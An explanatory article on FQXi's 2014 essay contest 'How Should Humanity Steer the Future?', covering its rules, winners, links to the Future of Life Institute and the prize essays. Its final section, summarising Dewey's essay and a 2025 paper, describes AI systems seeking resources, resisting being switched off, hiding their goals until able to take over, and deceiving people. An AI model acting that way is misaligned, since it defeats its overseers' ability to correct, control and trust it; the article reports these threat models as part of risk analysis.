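# The 2014 FQXi Essay Contest "How Should Humanity Steer the Future?"

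## The contest: its question, judging, winners and organizers

In 2014 the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), a nonprofit that funds research on the foundations of physics and cosmology, held an open essay contest on the question "How Should Humanity Steer the Future?" The contest drew 155 entries from people inside and outside universities, and FQXi gave prizes to sixteen of them. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder won the first prize of $10,000 for "How to Save the World". Other winners wrote about science teaching, archives, artificial intelligence (AI), play, space colonies and the limits of steering the future.

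FQXi began as a project of two cosmologists, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz. Tegmark launched it in October 2005 with seed money from the John Templeton Foundation, a charity known for promoting reconciliation between science and religion, according to Physics Today's *Foundational Questions Institute* (2005). It became a legal entity the following February, Aguirre wrote on a physics blog in *The Foundational Questions Institute*. FQXi's *About Us* reports more than $29 million in grants to date, for work on topics from the arrow of time to the nature of consciousness. The institute funds research that ordinary funders pass over as too speculative, and its essay contests, open to anybody, put similar questions to a wider public.

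FQXi ran the contest in partnership with the Templeton Foundation, the Gruber Foundation, *Scientific American* and Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype. Hossenfelder, who entered the contest, wondered how FQXi had come to choose a topic so far from quantum gravity. In her blog post *FQXi essay contest 2014* (2014), she wrote that she suspected the sponsors had influenced the choice. She had heard Tallinn speak at an FQXi conference in 2011 about his fear that AI would become a threat to humans, and she remembered his sincerity, though she did not share the fear. In *How Should Humanity Steer the Future?*, the book that grew out of the contest, the organizers Aguirre, Foster and Merali thank Tallinn as a partner but name Tegmark, then FQXi's scientific director, and Kavita Rajanna, its managing director, as "instrumental in the development of the contest".

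### What FQXi asked

*Foundational Questions Institute's Essay Contest* (2014), a repost on the blog African Prospects from 6 February 2014, preserves the full rules. Four days later, Sandberg (2014) sent the same wording of the question and judging criteria to a mailing list in *Essay contest*, so at least that part of the repost is reliable.

FQXi opened its brief by complaining that dark visions of the future are common in books and films and hopeful ones rare. It wanted entrants to avoid "potentially self-fulfilling prophecies of gloom and doom", because people who expect ruin may stop trying to prevent it, but still to think about "potential catastrophes". Several of the essays discuss the gravest kind, existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for good future development.

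Under the main question FQXi suggested three groups of sub-questions:

- What is the best state that humanity can realistically achieve?
- What is the plan for getting there, and who carries it out?
- What technology does the plan rely on, what are its risks, and how can people reduce them?

"Technology" here included practices and techniques, so a new way of teaching counted as much as a new machine. The second group rests on the large assumption that someone could carry out a plan for humanity. Entrants were free to reject this assumption, and some did.

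FQXi said essays should "touch on issues in physics and cosmology", or on a neighboring field such as biophysics, mathematics, complexity or the philosophy of physics. But it also told authors not to use the breadth of the theme to "shoehorn in" a pet topic. Hossenfelder thought some entries had done this by using the question to argue for one understanding of natural law over another, which seemed to her "quite a stretch". She had dropped her own idea of arguing that quantum gravity research would help with quantum computing and interstellar travel, because she judged it impractical and partly an advertisement for her own work.

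### How the judging worked

The contest accepted entries from 9 January to 18 April 2014. Each person could submit one essay, alone or with others. Essays had to be in English and at most nine pages or 25,000 characters long, plus up to one page of references and two pages of technical notes. FQXi checked each essay against the rules and, within ten days, posted the eligible ones with the author's name and a short biography on its public forum, where anyone could comment.

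In the next stage, the community rating, every FQXi member and approved entrant could score essays from 1 to 10 until 30 May. This gave entrants an incentive to mark down their rivals. FQXi threatened to discard the votes of anyone who traded ratings or down-voted in bulk, and in extreme cases to disqualify their essays. Members of the public could also score essays, but their scores did not directly affect the prizes.

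FQXi used the ratings to choose about forty finalists from the 155 entries. An FQXi member's essay qualified automatically if the member had rated five other entries and left a suitable comment or question on each. The remaining places went to the essays with the highest community ratings among those rated by at least ten people, a minimum meant to stop a few friends from voting an essay into the final. If more than twenty members qualified automatically, FQXi would add places so that other entrants still had a fair share.

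A panel of experts, chosen by FQXi and kept secret, then read the finalists and ranked them. Community scores could qualify an essay for the panel's review, but under the rules they did not decide its prize.

Both the panel and the community were to judge essays on relevance and interest, with relevance counting for one third and interest for two thirds:

score = (1/3 × relevance) + (2/3 × interest)

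Interest counted twice as much as relevance. An essay rated 9 for relevance and 6 for interest would score 3 + 4 = 7, while one rated 6 for relevance and 9 for interest would score 2 + 6 = 8. In practice the weighting was probably less exact, since community raters entered a single number and had to weigh the two criteria in their heads.

"Interest" covered originality, technical correctness, rigor "to the degree of a published work or grant proposal", good writing, and clarity to readers at about the level of *Scientific American*. Whether a plan would work was not a separate criterion, though judges could consider it under rigor or under the sub-question about what humanity can "realistically achieve". A judge could still properly reward a fresh and well-argued proposal that nobody would ever carry out. A prize is therefore much stronger evidence that a panel found an essay original and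 well made than that its proposal is sound.

FQXi has since tightened the procedure. In its 2025 competition, it withheld authors' names until it announced the winners and appointed at least two "Expert Readers" to score every eligible essay during the open rating period, partly to guard against rating fraud. Finalists were chosen from the top scores and the expert readers' recommendations, with no automatic places for members, and authors had to rate three assigned essays to be eligible. In 2014, raters could see whose essay they were scoring, and there were no expert readers to recommend a non-member's essay that the community had overlooked. FQXi's winners page shows the 2025 rules directly above the 2014 results, so readers can easily mistake them for the 2014 rules.

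### The winners and the money

FQXi promised to announce the results on or about 31 August 2014. They were out by 1 September, when ISTI-CNR (2014), the Italian research institute where Tommaso Bolognesi worked, posted news of his fourth prize. The prize amounts below are the ones FQXi announced in advance.

| Prize | Author | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| First ($10,000) | Sabine Hossenfelder | How to Save the World |
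| Second ($5,000) | Daniel Dewey | Crucial Phenomena |
| Second ($5,000) | Jens C. Niemeyer | How to Avoid Steering Blindly: The Case for a Robust Repository of Human Knowledge |
| Third ($2,000) | Preston Estep and Alexander Hoekstra | The Leverage and Centrality of Mind |
| Third ($2,000) | Mohammed M. Khalil | Improving Science for a Better Future |
| Third ($2,000) | Travis Norsen | Back to the Future: Crowdsourcing Innovation by Refocusing Science Education |
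| Third ($2,000) | Dean Rickles | A Participatory Future of Humanity |
| Third ($2,000) | Rick Searle | The Cartography of the Future: Recovering Utopia for the 21st Century |
| Third ($2,000) | Tejinder Singh | Enlightenment Is Not for the Buddha Alone |
| Fourth ($1,000) | Tommaso Bolognesi | Humanity Is Much More than the Sum of Humans |
| Fourth ($1,000) | Jonathan J. Dickau | Recognizing the Value of Play |
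| Fourth ($1,000) | George Gantz | The Tip of the Spear |
| Fourth ($1,000) | Flavio Mercati | U-Turn or U Die |
| Fourth ($1,000) | Georgina Parry | Smooth Seas Do Not Make Good Sailors |
| Special commendation ($1,000) | Robin Hanson | Look Hard, Then Steer Slightly |
| Special commendation ($1,000) | Laurence Hitterdale | A Rope over an Abyss |

FQXi's list credits "The Leverage and Centrality of Mind" to Hoekstra alone, but the book lists Estep and Hoekstra, in that order. Under the rules, co-authors split a prize equally.

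The awards do not match the scheme that FQXi had announced. That scheme allowed up to twenty prizes: one first, two seconds, five thirds, ten fourths and up to two special commendations, or $42,000 if the panel used them all. The actual list has six third prizes and only five fourth prizes. If the announced amounts held, FQXi paid out $39,000:

10,000 + (2 × 5,000) + (6 × 2,000) + (5 × 1,000) + (2 × 1,000) = 39,000

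FQXi had reserved the right to choose winners at its "sole and absolute discretion", so the change broke no rule. Besides the additional $1,000, the extra third prize brought an invitation to join FQXi, which winners of the top three grades received but fourth-prize winners did not.

Hanson's commendation is odd because FQXi had reserved the prize for "non-professional and/or non-academic" entrants, and he is a professor of economics. He had announced his entry in a blog post, *Humanity Can’t Steer Its Future Much*, where he said he could not recall applying to an essay contest before.

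### The book

Springer published a collection from the contest in its Frontiers series, with a preface from 2015 and a copyright date of 2016. Aguirre edited it with Brendan Foster and Zeeya Merali, both of FQXi. It contains fourteen of the sixteen winning essays and omits the two commendations, which were skeptical pieces by Hanson and Hitterdale. The editors invited the authors to expand their essays and add technical detail for a more professional readership, so the chapters may differ from what the panel read in 2014.

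Aguirre and colleagues call this the most diverse group of winners of any FQXi contest. The contributors had worked in high energy physics, cosmology and philosophy, but also in genetics, software engineering, business, and audio and video production. According to the editors' summaries, two chapters assess long-term risks, four concern people's attitudes to the future, four deal with education, research and the storage of knowledge, and three look beyond Earth. In the opening chapter, which is separate from these groups, Hossenfelder asks what use the other plans would be if nobody acted on them.

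### Did the contest give rise to the Future of Life Institute?

The editors claim that the contest's success, and the urgency of the issues it raised, "inspired the foundation of a separate body, the Future of Life Institute". The Future of Life Institute (FLI) went on to become one of the best-known organizations campaigning on the dangers of AI.

The dates make the claim hard to accept as it stands. Future of Life Institute's *Our history* puts the founding in May 2014, and Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, gives the official launch as 24 May. Community rating still had six days to run, and the panel had not yet ranked the finalists. FLI also had its name before the launch. On 1 May, in The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek and Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell listed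 it among four nonprofits doing serious research on the risks of AI. On 22 April, the blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* had quoted an earlier version of their article that already included FLI in the list. Entries had closed only four days before that post, and FQXi had allowed itself up to ten days to post the last of them.

So neither the finished contest nor the choice of winners can have inspired FLI. But FQXi had been posting entries since January, and running the contest may well have persuaded its organizers that the subject needed its own institution. Aguirre is a good source on this, because he helped found both FLI and FQXi and was in effect describing his own motives. However, AI was a minor theme in the essays he was introducing, and the editors' chapter summaries mention it for only one of the fourteen, Dewey's. FLI's concern with AI more likely came from its founders,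 one of whom had been giving talks on the danger since 2011.

Tegmark and Aguirre founded FQXi and were also among the founders of FLI. *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015) lists Tegmark as scientific director of FQXi and president of FLI. Aguirre still heads FQXi's board, according to FQXi's *Our Team*, and by 2024 he was also FLI's executive director. Tallinn had a looser tie to FQXi, as a conference speaker and a sponsor of the contest. He was also one of FLI's five founding members, according to *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, 2014).

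FQXi had asked how humanity should "steer its own course" in light of new technologies. FLI's mission statement, as CSER quoted it at FLI's launch, also included "positive ways for humanity to steer its own course considering new technologies and challenges". FQXi's wording was public by early February, so FLI's founders either borrowed it from the contest or had written both.

In *November 2014 Newsletter*, Galef (2014) told FLI's subscribers that the results were out and described the contest as one that "we ran in partnership with" FQXi. But FLI was not among the partners in the February rules, and it had not yet launched when entries opened. Galef's "we" most likely refers to Tegmark, Aguirre and Tallinn, who had all worked on the contest or paid for it before FLI launched. The same few people set up the contest and the institute within months of each other, so one need not have led to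 the other, and the record fits a common origin better than the editors' version.

As of 2026, FLI campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced AI, and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. In September it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and United Nations officials called for negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

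## Winning proposals to help societies learn, remember and adapt

Most of the prize-winning essays proposed ways for societies to learn faster, keep what they know or take the future more seriously. But Hossenfelder (2016), in *How to Save the World*, argued that humanity already has plenty of ideas and lacks a way to act on them. The chapters described here, including hers, are expanded book versions of the essays.

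### Why people do not act on what they know

Humans adapt by learning, which is much faster than genetic change. Hossenfelder thinks that even learning has become too slow. Political and economic systems still adapt by trial and error, while problems such as climate change, water shortages and fragile financial systems build up. Individuals could push these systems to change, but they would first have to understand the combined effects of billions of people's actions, which the human brain did not evolve to do.

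The information often exists, but it is "expensive" in Hossenfelder's sense because finding and understanding it takes time and energy. Somebody holding an empty plastic bottle could look up how likely it is to end up in the ocean, but the search would take far longer than throwing the bottle away and bring almost no personal benefit.

She does not expect education to solve this. "We've tried long enough to educate them," she writes, and calls the well-informed citizen a utopia. As evidence of how people decide, she cites a Princeton study in which participants judged the competence of political candidates from split-second looks at photographs. Their judgments predicted the winners very well. She concludes that information must take so little effort to use that people can act on it by feeling. Dieters already do something similar when they pin a photo to the fridge or use apps that award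 points for eating well. Both methods make people respond immediately to a distant goal.

Hossenfelder harshly criticized organizations that gather knowledge without feeding it back to the public. She said the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied threats to human survival, had "next to no influence on the future of humanity". She said the same of data projects such as the United Nations Global Pulse. She gave no evidence for this, and she seems to have counted only influence on the general public. An institute can also have influence by persuading a few officials or engineers. Daniel Dewey, who worked at the institute, tried something similar in his second-prize essay, where he asked governments to fund research.

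### How a priority map would work

Hossenfelder proposes the priority map, a personal record of values that people can use to check a decision at a glance. Users record their values, tastes, political attitudes and tolerance for risk, at first through questionnaires. They can update the map and choose which parts to share. Institutions that study society and the environment then supply information on how actions relate to these priorities. Users consult the map when a decision has consequences too large or remote for them to foresee.

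Take a shopper choosing between two bags of coffee. Hossenfelder gives no formula for the match, but a simple version would be a weighted average. Suppose the shopper gives a weight of 0.5 to farmers' incomes, 0.3 to the environment and 0.2 to a low price, and that institutions rate each coffee out of ten on all three. With invented ratings, the results might be:

fair-trade coffee: (0.5 × 8) + (0.3 × 6) + (0.2 × 3) = 6.4

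ordinary coffee: (0.5 × 3) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.2 × 9) = 4.8

The shopper sees only a color or a simple picture, not the arithmetic behind it. It shows her that the fair-trade coffee fits her priorities better, and she decides in a second.

Information also flows the other way. If many shoppers say they care about farmers but still buy the cheaper coffee, the shared parts of their maps show a tension that sales figures would not show. Hossenfelder's own example is the mortgage crisis of 2008. Some bankers and brokers felt the loans they were making were wrong, and one even felt sick over it, but nothing recorded their unease. She suggests that a record of the conflict between keeping a job and acting rightly could have served as an early warning.

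Her plan has five steps:

1. Give scientists priority maps for judging research and candidates.
2. Feed what the maps reveal back into the academic system, so that its measures of success change with scientists' priorities.
3. Offer maps to everybody, adding social, political and personal values.
4. Feed the results back into social systems in the same way.
5. Connect the maps to the brain, so that people feel a match directly.

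Scientists come first because everyone else's maps would depend on their findings, and Hossenfelder thinks the academic system is bad at learning. Scientists could also use the maps immediately, since they face more papers and job applications than they can read. The brain implants are the most speculative part of the plan, but the first four steps could go ahead without them.

### Would cheap information change what people do?

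The plan assumes that most people already care about global problems and only need help acting on them. Hossenfelder admits that she may be naïve about this. She says that if people do not care about plastic in the oceans, information that is easier to get will make no difference, and she has no right to impose her values on them.

But people can care and still not act. Another winner, the philosopher Dean Rickles, points out that drinkers know a hangover will follow and drink anyway. Those consequences are personal and only hours away. Global problems add a further obstacle, because one purchase makes almost no difference to them. An accurate map might show the shopper this, and so give her a reason to leave the effort to others. Points or pleasant sensations might keep her going, but then her behavior would be changing more because of the reward than because of the information.

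Conflicts between priorities are easier to handle within one person than between people. When fellow entrants raised the problem, Hossenfelder replied that contradictory preferences mean that no decision serves all of them, and that users can revise their maps. This is a fair answer for the shopper, who can see the trade-off and choose, but it does not help when a coffee grower wants higher prices and a poor customer wants lower ones. Hossenfelder accepted that better information was necessary but not sufficient, and that societies would still need a way to combine people's values into decisions, which her essay does not provide.

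Manipulation is the more serious danger. If an institution rated the fair-trade coffee's benefit to farmers at 4 instead of 8, its score would fall from 6.4 to 4.4, below the ordinary coffee's, even though the shopper's values had not changed. She would have no reason to notice. Hossenfelder expects several institutions to supply competing estimates and the scientific method to correct errors over time. She also told other entrants that users could weigh a provider's motives and track record. But the map is meant to save users that effort, and the plan doesn't include independent auditors, which most users would need to check providers for them.

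Entrants also raised a practical doubt, noting that programmers had for decades built tools that ask people for their preferences and then recommend a decision, but few had become popular. The successful ones mostly learned from past choices or gave everyone similar advice. Hossenfelder thought the existing tools were a beginning and that their development needed a push, which she later tried to provide.

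### What became of the first step

In 2014 Hossenfelder had suggested that software could compare keywords from job candidates' publications with those of the committee members choosing between them. Price and Hossenfelder (2018), in *Measuring Scientific Broadness*, developed a closely related technique. They took the titles and abstracts of about 1.35 million papers on arXiv, a server where physicists, mathematicians and others post their work, and extracted 40,000 keywords. A statistical model sorted the keywords into 50 topics and estimated how each author's work divided among them. The authors then defined broadness as the Shannon entropy of that division:

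H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an author's work on topic i. Someone who works on a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as the work spreads more evenly over more topics. When Price and Hossenfelder split each author's papers randomly into halves, the scores for the two halves correlated at 0.94, so the measure is stable. It correlated at only 0.45 with a simpler measure based on arXiv's subject categories, which leaves more doubt about whether it captures what people mean by breadth. They did not claim that broad researchers are better. Different jobs need different degrees of specialization, so whoever is hiring has to decide how much breadth should count.

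SciMeter, a website built by Tom Price and Tobias Mistele, gave users that choice. In the blog post *Measuring science the right way. Your way* (2019), Hossenfelder announced an update that let users design their own measures of scientific impact and use them to sort, for example, a list of applicants. FQXi paid for the work.

This completed much of Hossenfelder's first step. But SciMeter's measures covered only publication data, while a full priority map would also include a scientist's views on which fields are promising and what makes a good colleague. The second step required a way to combine users' measures and feed them back into the academic system, and she announced no such method.

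She claimed that adaptable measures made gaming "impossible", since researchers could not tailor their work to a changing target. That is too strong, because many custom measures would still use paper and citation counts, and a researcher who inflated those counts would do better on most of them.

Money was the more immediate problem. SciMeter used only arXiv data, and Hossenfelder told a reader that she could not afford to extend it and that much of the other data was proprietary. In *Measuring Science Your Way*, a set of conference slides, Hossenfelder (2020) was still asking for advice because she had "great difficulty getting funding". Her belief that existing technology was good enough for the first step held up well. But supplying information that is easy to use can be expensive, and she had not considered in her essay who would pay.

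### Can anyone calculate the consequences?

A priority map depends on accurate predictions, but Tommaso Bolognesi, in his chapter of the collection edited by Aguirre and colleagues, doubts that anyone can predict humanity's future in detail. Much of the chapter is a playful conversation with his nephew about whether the universe is a kind of software, but the last part is about forecasting. It starts with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule. Some automata have very simple rules, yet the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. Changing one cell can set off effects that spread unpredictably, and people are far more complicated than cells.

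Bolognesi is more hopeful about simulations of many interacting agents. The economist Thomas Schelling used one to study segregation, and a later model called Sugarscape put simulated people on a 51-by-51 grid with unequal supplies of sugar and spice. Bolognesi suggests that data from social networks could improve such models enough to help anticipate problems and test solutions. A government might use such a model to learn which policies tend to work, but it would be much less useful to a shopper who wants to know the effects of buying one bag of coffee.

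### A store of knowledge for after a disaster

Hossenfelder's system would depend entirely on computers and networks. Jens Niemeyer, who shared the second prize, considered what would happen if they failed. More and more knowledge exists only in digital form, so a global disaster could destroy large parts of it at once. To keep survivors from "steering blindly", in the words of his title, he called for a secure physical repository that they could read without computers or electricity.

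Such a store has to survive the disaster, and people who may know nothing about it have to be able to find, read and understand it. Microfilm partly meets these requirements, because reading it takes only light and a magnifying lens. But a microfilm archive preserves only what its founders chose to photograph, and readers still need to know the language and the science to use it.

Deciding what to store is therefore as hard as making it last. In another winning essay, Travis Norsen quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who proposed that if only one sentence could survive a cataclysm, it should be that all things are made of atoms. Norsen then describes how chemists argued about atoms for most of the nineteenth century, even though they had the evidence. Survivors who found Feynman's sentence would have little reason to believe it without the experiments and reasoning behind it.

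The case for a repository also depends on the size of the disaster. A repository would be unnecessary after a small disaster, because other copies would survive, and useless after one so large that nobody was left to read it. It is worth building if a catastrophe between these extremes is reasonably likely and its contents would speed up recovery. Even a modest chance of such a catastrophe might justify the cost, since printing or engraving pages is cheap compared with rediscovering their contents.

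### Reforming science and its teaching

Three winners were more hopeful about education than Hossenfelder. In Aguirre and colleagues' book, Norsen complains that textbooks present science as settled truths and leave out the disputes that settled them. He wants students to work through real controversies, such as the one between Ptolemy's system, which put the Earth at the center of the universe, and Copernicus's, which put the Sun there. The basic versions of both systems predict the same positions for Mars as seen from Earth, because they add the same two circular motions in a different order. Copernicus's system was not much more accurate, and convincing evidence for it, such as Galileo's observation of the phases of Venus, came only generations later.

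Norsen hopes that students who know this history will be readier to take on open questions, including what quantum mechanics implies about reality. This is plausible, but a better physics course is far from certain to produce more scientific revolutions. Courses of this kind have existed for decades, but mostly for students who were not going to become scientists, so nobody has really tried his plan.

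To improve research itself, Mohammed Khalil proposed undergraduate degrees built around problems such as renewable energy, journals that publish failed experiments, and review articles that researchers keep up to date like Wikipedia pages. He had good evidence of a problem. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen had tried to confirm 53 landmark cancer papers and succeeded with six. In another test, about 60 percent of 304 open-access journals accepted a deliberately flawed paper. These figures support Hossenfelder's decision to start with science, since priority maps built on unreliable findings would mislead their users. But Khalil also wanted researchers to rate one another's papers, which would give them another score to chase.

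Jonathan Dickau argues that a playful attitude is the source of discovery in both children and physicists, and that managers who demand predictable results from research slow discovery down. He draws on studies by the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who found that young children at play test how things work much as experimenters do. His evidence about adults is weaker because it consists largely of remarks by eminent physicists, which don't show how many equally playful colleagues discovered nothing.

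### Changing attitudes to the future

Rickles thinks that short-sightedness is a more basic problem than a lack of information. People push burdens onto their future selves, and societies push them onto later generations, because the present feels more real. Preston Estep and Alexander Hoekstra likewise trace humanity's problems to the human mind. Rickles takes inspiration from QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which probabilities express an agent's expectations and measurement is a creative act, but he says QBism is not itself a solution. His practical suggestions come from psychology, especially the marshmallow experiment, in which children could have one marshmallow at once or two if they waited fifteen minutes. He would train people early to resist instant rewards, and he is open to biomedical intervention. He acknowledges that psychologists disagree about what the experiment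 shows. Some children may take the first marshmallow because they have learned not to count on a second.

Tejinder Singh wants people to live in the here and now, because he blames anxiety, greed and war on minds that dwell on the past and future. This is closer to the preceding advice than it seems, since he still wants people to plan and objects only to worrying. He proposes teaching meditation in schools and universities, and perhaps making spirituality classes compulsory at work. He acknowledges that the plan is circular, because governments would have to introduce the training and their members have the same untrained minds as everyone else. He offers little evidence that calmer individuals would make states more peaceful.

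Rick Searle worries that people have stopped imagining better societies and treat the course of technology as fixed. He wants to revive utopias, both as a standard for judging existing societies and as small communities that test new ways of living. Most of the experiments would fail, he says, but the wider society could copy the few that worked. This is trial and error, which Hossenfelder considered too slow, but Searle would run many trials at once and keep the failures small. The weakness of his proposal is that an arrangement that suits a few hundred volunteers may not suit a country.

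### Survival and life beyond Earth

The last three winners in the book all considered life beyond Earth. According to the summaries by Aguirre and colleagues, George Gantz urged people to draw on love, respect and humility as they prepare for possible contact with an alien civilization. Flavio Mercati used history to argue that humanity must reach an equilibrium with its environment, and that future settlers on other planets will depend on preserving biodiversity. Georgina Parry wrote a short story about survivors of overpopulation and climate change who live in a highly technological society and are considering a move to another world.

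Rickles objects to treating a move into space as an escape. Stephen Hawking had said that humans must spread into space to survive, and Rickles replies that settlers would take their destructive habits with them. Mercati's settlers would at least have to learn to live within their environment before they left. But Hawking's case does not depend on better behavior, because a settlement that could support itself without help from Earth could survive a disaster that destroyed humanity here, even if the settlers were no wiser.

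## Two prize essays on artificial intelligence: study the risks, or improve human minds

Two of the prize essays treated AI as a serious danger but proposed different responses. In *Crucial Phenomena*, Dewey asked governments to fund research on how AI and biotechnology could cut humanity's future short. He held a fellowship on machine superintelligence at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group whose influence Hossenfelder had dismissed. Preston Estep and Alexander Hoekstra thought people were badly equipped to handle such dangers and wanted to improve the human mind first.

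### Why Dewey wanted a large future

Dewey's argument has three premises:

1. Value adds up. More of a good thing is better, and the benefit of adding more does not shrink quickly.
2. Intrinsic value does not depend on the date. A happy life counts the same in 571 BC as in 2014.
3. The long-term future could hold vastly more good things than the years before 2100. The universe should stay usable for billions of years, and better technology could open up the resources of the solar system and then the galaxy.

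If all three hold, and if people alive now can affect the far future, doing so is probably much more important than anything they can do for the 86 years between 2014 and 2100. The second premise is the easiest to defend. A fellow entrant objected that a nuclear physicist's samples would have been almost useless in ancient times, but Dewey meant what is good in itself, not what is useful.

The first premise is more doubtful. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people. Most of us would not swap a guarantee of that society for a 99.9 percent risk of extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something even better. Yet if value adds up without limit, some future is large enough to justify the gamble. We can avoid this conclusion by supposing that value has a ceiling. A society like this might then already be close to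 it, and further growth would add little. Extinction would still be a terrible loss, so a weaker premise would still support Dewey's concern with survival, but not his interest in galaxies.

Bostrom had already offered a rule of thumb for people who care about the long term. Maxipok, as he called it, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. To apply it, people have to agree on which futures are desirable. Dewey wanted something more concrete, so he measured the future by its size:

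size = duration × breadth

Duration is how long humanity lasts, and breadth is the amount of matter, energy and other resources that humans control. A civilization that used one star for a million years would be as large as one that used a thousand stars for a thousand years. Dewey's own rule, Aim for Large, is to maximize the probability that humanity's future is Large instead of Small. Hitterdale, who put preventing disaster first, told him this might be too ambitious for this century.

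### Does a larger future mean a better one?

Dewey thought size was a good guide because almost every kind of existential catastrophe on Bostrom's list leaves humanity with a short or narrow future. The exception is a future in which people replace themselves with machines that turn out not to be conscious, since that civilization could fill the galaxy for billions of years without anyone to enjoy it.

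An invented case shows how much this exception can matter. Policy A gives a 90 percent chance of a Large future, but only half of its Large futures are good. Policy B gives an 80 percent chance of a Large future, and 90 percent of its Large futures are good. The chances of a future that is both Large and good are:

policy A: 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45

policy B: 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

Anyone who aims for Large has to choose A, although B offers a far better chance of a good future. A would match B only if 80 percent of its Large futures were good.

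Dewey concedes that not all Large futures are good and that his rule loses some nuance, but he thinks the gain in concreteness is worth it. In a footnote he assumes that future humans "will figure out how to do something good, given enough size". That is a lot to assume in an essay about AI, because the beings in control of a Large future might not be human or might answer to one dictator.

Maxipok copes better with the invented case, provided the bad futures are bad enough to count as catastrophes. It fails when the loss is milder. Forethought imagines governments that could remove a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, at the cost of making all future civilization 5 percent less valuable. To compare the two effects, Forethought splits the change in expected value into two parts:

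change = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, K is the average value of the future if people do avoid it, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after the action. With the original future worth 100, the result is:

(1.00 − 0.99) × 100 + 1.00 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

The world government makes things worse, yet someone following either maxipok or Aim for Large would favor it. Both principles would be safe to follow if every future were either very good or nearly worthless. Bostrom said, in a comment Dewey quotes, that his concept was most useful in that situation. Forethought doubts that futures divide this way, since an immortal dictator, for example, could run a stable society of almost any quality.

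In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that most of the potential gain may come from improving the future rather than ensuring survival. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century but would then achieve only 10 percent of the best feasible value. Removing all risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent of that value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views, but he thinks improving the quality of the future is probably harder, so he puts the two kinds of work only "in the same ballpark".

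Maxipok still has defenders. In the discussion of *Against Maxipok*, an online summary of Forethought's argument, one reader pointed out that any rule of thumb will sometimes give wrong answers and should be judged by whether another rule would do better. Another noted that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values should shape it. This second defense applies even better to Aim for Large, because rival governments can discuss survival and resources without agreeing on what a good life is. But they would also have to settle who controls advanced AI and for what purpose, which is among the hardest questions they would face, and Dewey's rule doesn't help them answer it.

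### Which facts decide the size of the future

Dewey describes the future as a game between Humanity and Nature. Humanity makes choices, Nature sets the facts that determine how those choices turn out, and Humanity would play much better if it could see Nature's move first. He calls the most important of these facts "crucial phenomena" and sorts them into four kinds.

| Kind | Effect on humanity's future | One of Dewey's examples |
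|---|---|---|
| Duration-limiting | Sets a bound on how long it can last | The time protons take to decay |
| Breadth-limiting | Sets a bound on the resources within reach | The rate at which the universe expands |
| Duration-transformative | Makes some choices greatly lengthen or shorten it | Whether a particle accelerator could set off a reaction that destroys the Earth |
| Breadth-transformative | Makes some choices greatly widen or narrow it | Self-copying space probes that could waste cosmic resources |

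People cannot change the limits, but knowing them would help people decide how cautiously to proceed. A civilization that overestimated its remaining time might put off useful investments for too long. Dewey gives more attention to the two transformative phenomena that he thinks bear on near-term decisions: the dangers of biological engineering, and how fast AI could improve and how easily people could misuse it.

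### Would AI improve in sudden jumps?

Dewey gives three reasons to think it might. One is a possible overhang. A capability may need several ingredients at once, such as fast chips, plenty of data and the right algorithm. If chips reached a hundred times the necessary power before anyone found the algorithm, the first working system could run a hundred times faster than it needed to, or as a hundred copies.

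The history of language models fits this only in part. Their developers have had to keep buying more computing power, so chips have been scarce rather than sitting unused. But chips bought to train a model can afterwards run many copies of it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise says that an AI, unlike a lone human, could copy itself as far as its computing resources allowed.

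Dewey also expected a jump once machines had the skills that let children learn other skills from human culture. A system with those skills could work through books and websites and quickly learn to do whatever nobody had yet automated. This was his best forecast, although the broad learning came unevenly and over several years. Developers later built their most capable systems by training them on enormous amounts of human text. By early 2025, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, AI systems had mastered 200 languages and could beat most people in mathematics and programming competitions, but they lacked other abilities.

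His third reason, which he considered perhaps the most significant, was that AI could learn to do AI research. AI systems that took over the research could build better AI researchers, which could build still better ones. Dewey calls the resulting acceleration an intelligence explosion, following the mathematician I. J. Good, who described the idea in the 1960s.

Dewey claimed only that an intelligence explosion was plausible, and Anthropic, the leading AI developer that makes the Claude models, now agrees. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Anthropic has warned that AI systems may begin improving themselves sooner than many people believe, and that it wants the world to be able to slow or pause development. The warning is a forecast and doesn't show that an explosion has begun.

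### Accidental misuse and public research

Dewey mainly feared an AI accident caused by people who meant no harm. He relied on two arguments. First, designers may find it very hard to give a superintelligent system a task description that rules out disastrous results. Second, systems with quite different tasks may share some intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, because these make nearly any task easier.

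*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* extends the second argument. A self-preserving AI weaker than humans would have reason to hide its goals, and any bargain with it would probably last only until it was strong enough to take over. The paper also cites experiments in which AI systems have already deceived people when this helped them reach a goal.

Dewey wanted governments to fund research on crucial phenomena to find out how serious such dangers are, starting with the largest effects and the nearest decisions. He also wanted anyone to be able to check the evidence, because a government acting for everybody needs better grounds than hunches or private information. He knew that researchers always ask for more funding, so he set out his reasoning at length to let readers judge it apart from his motives.

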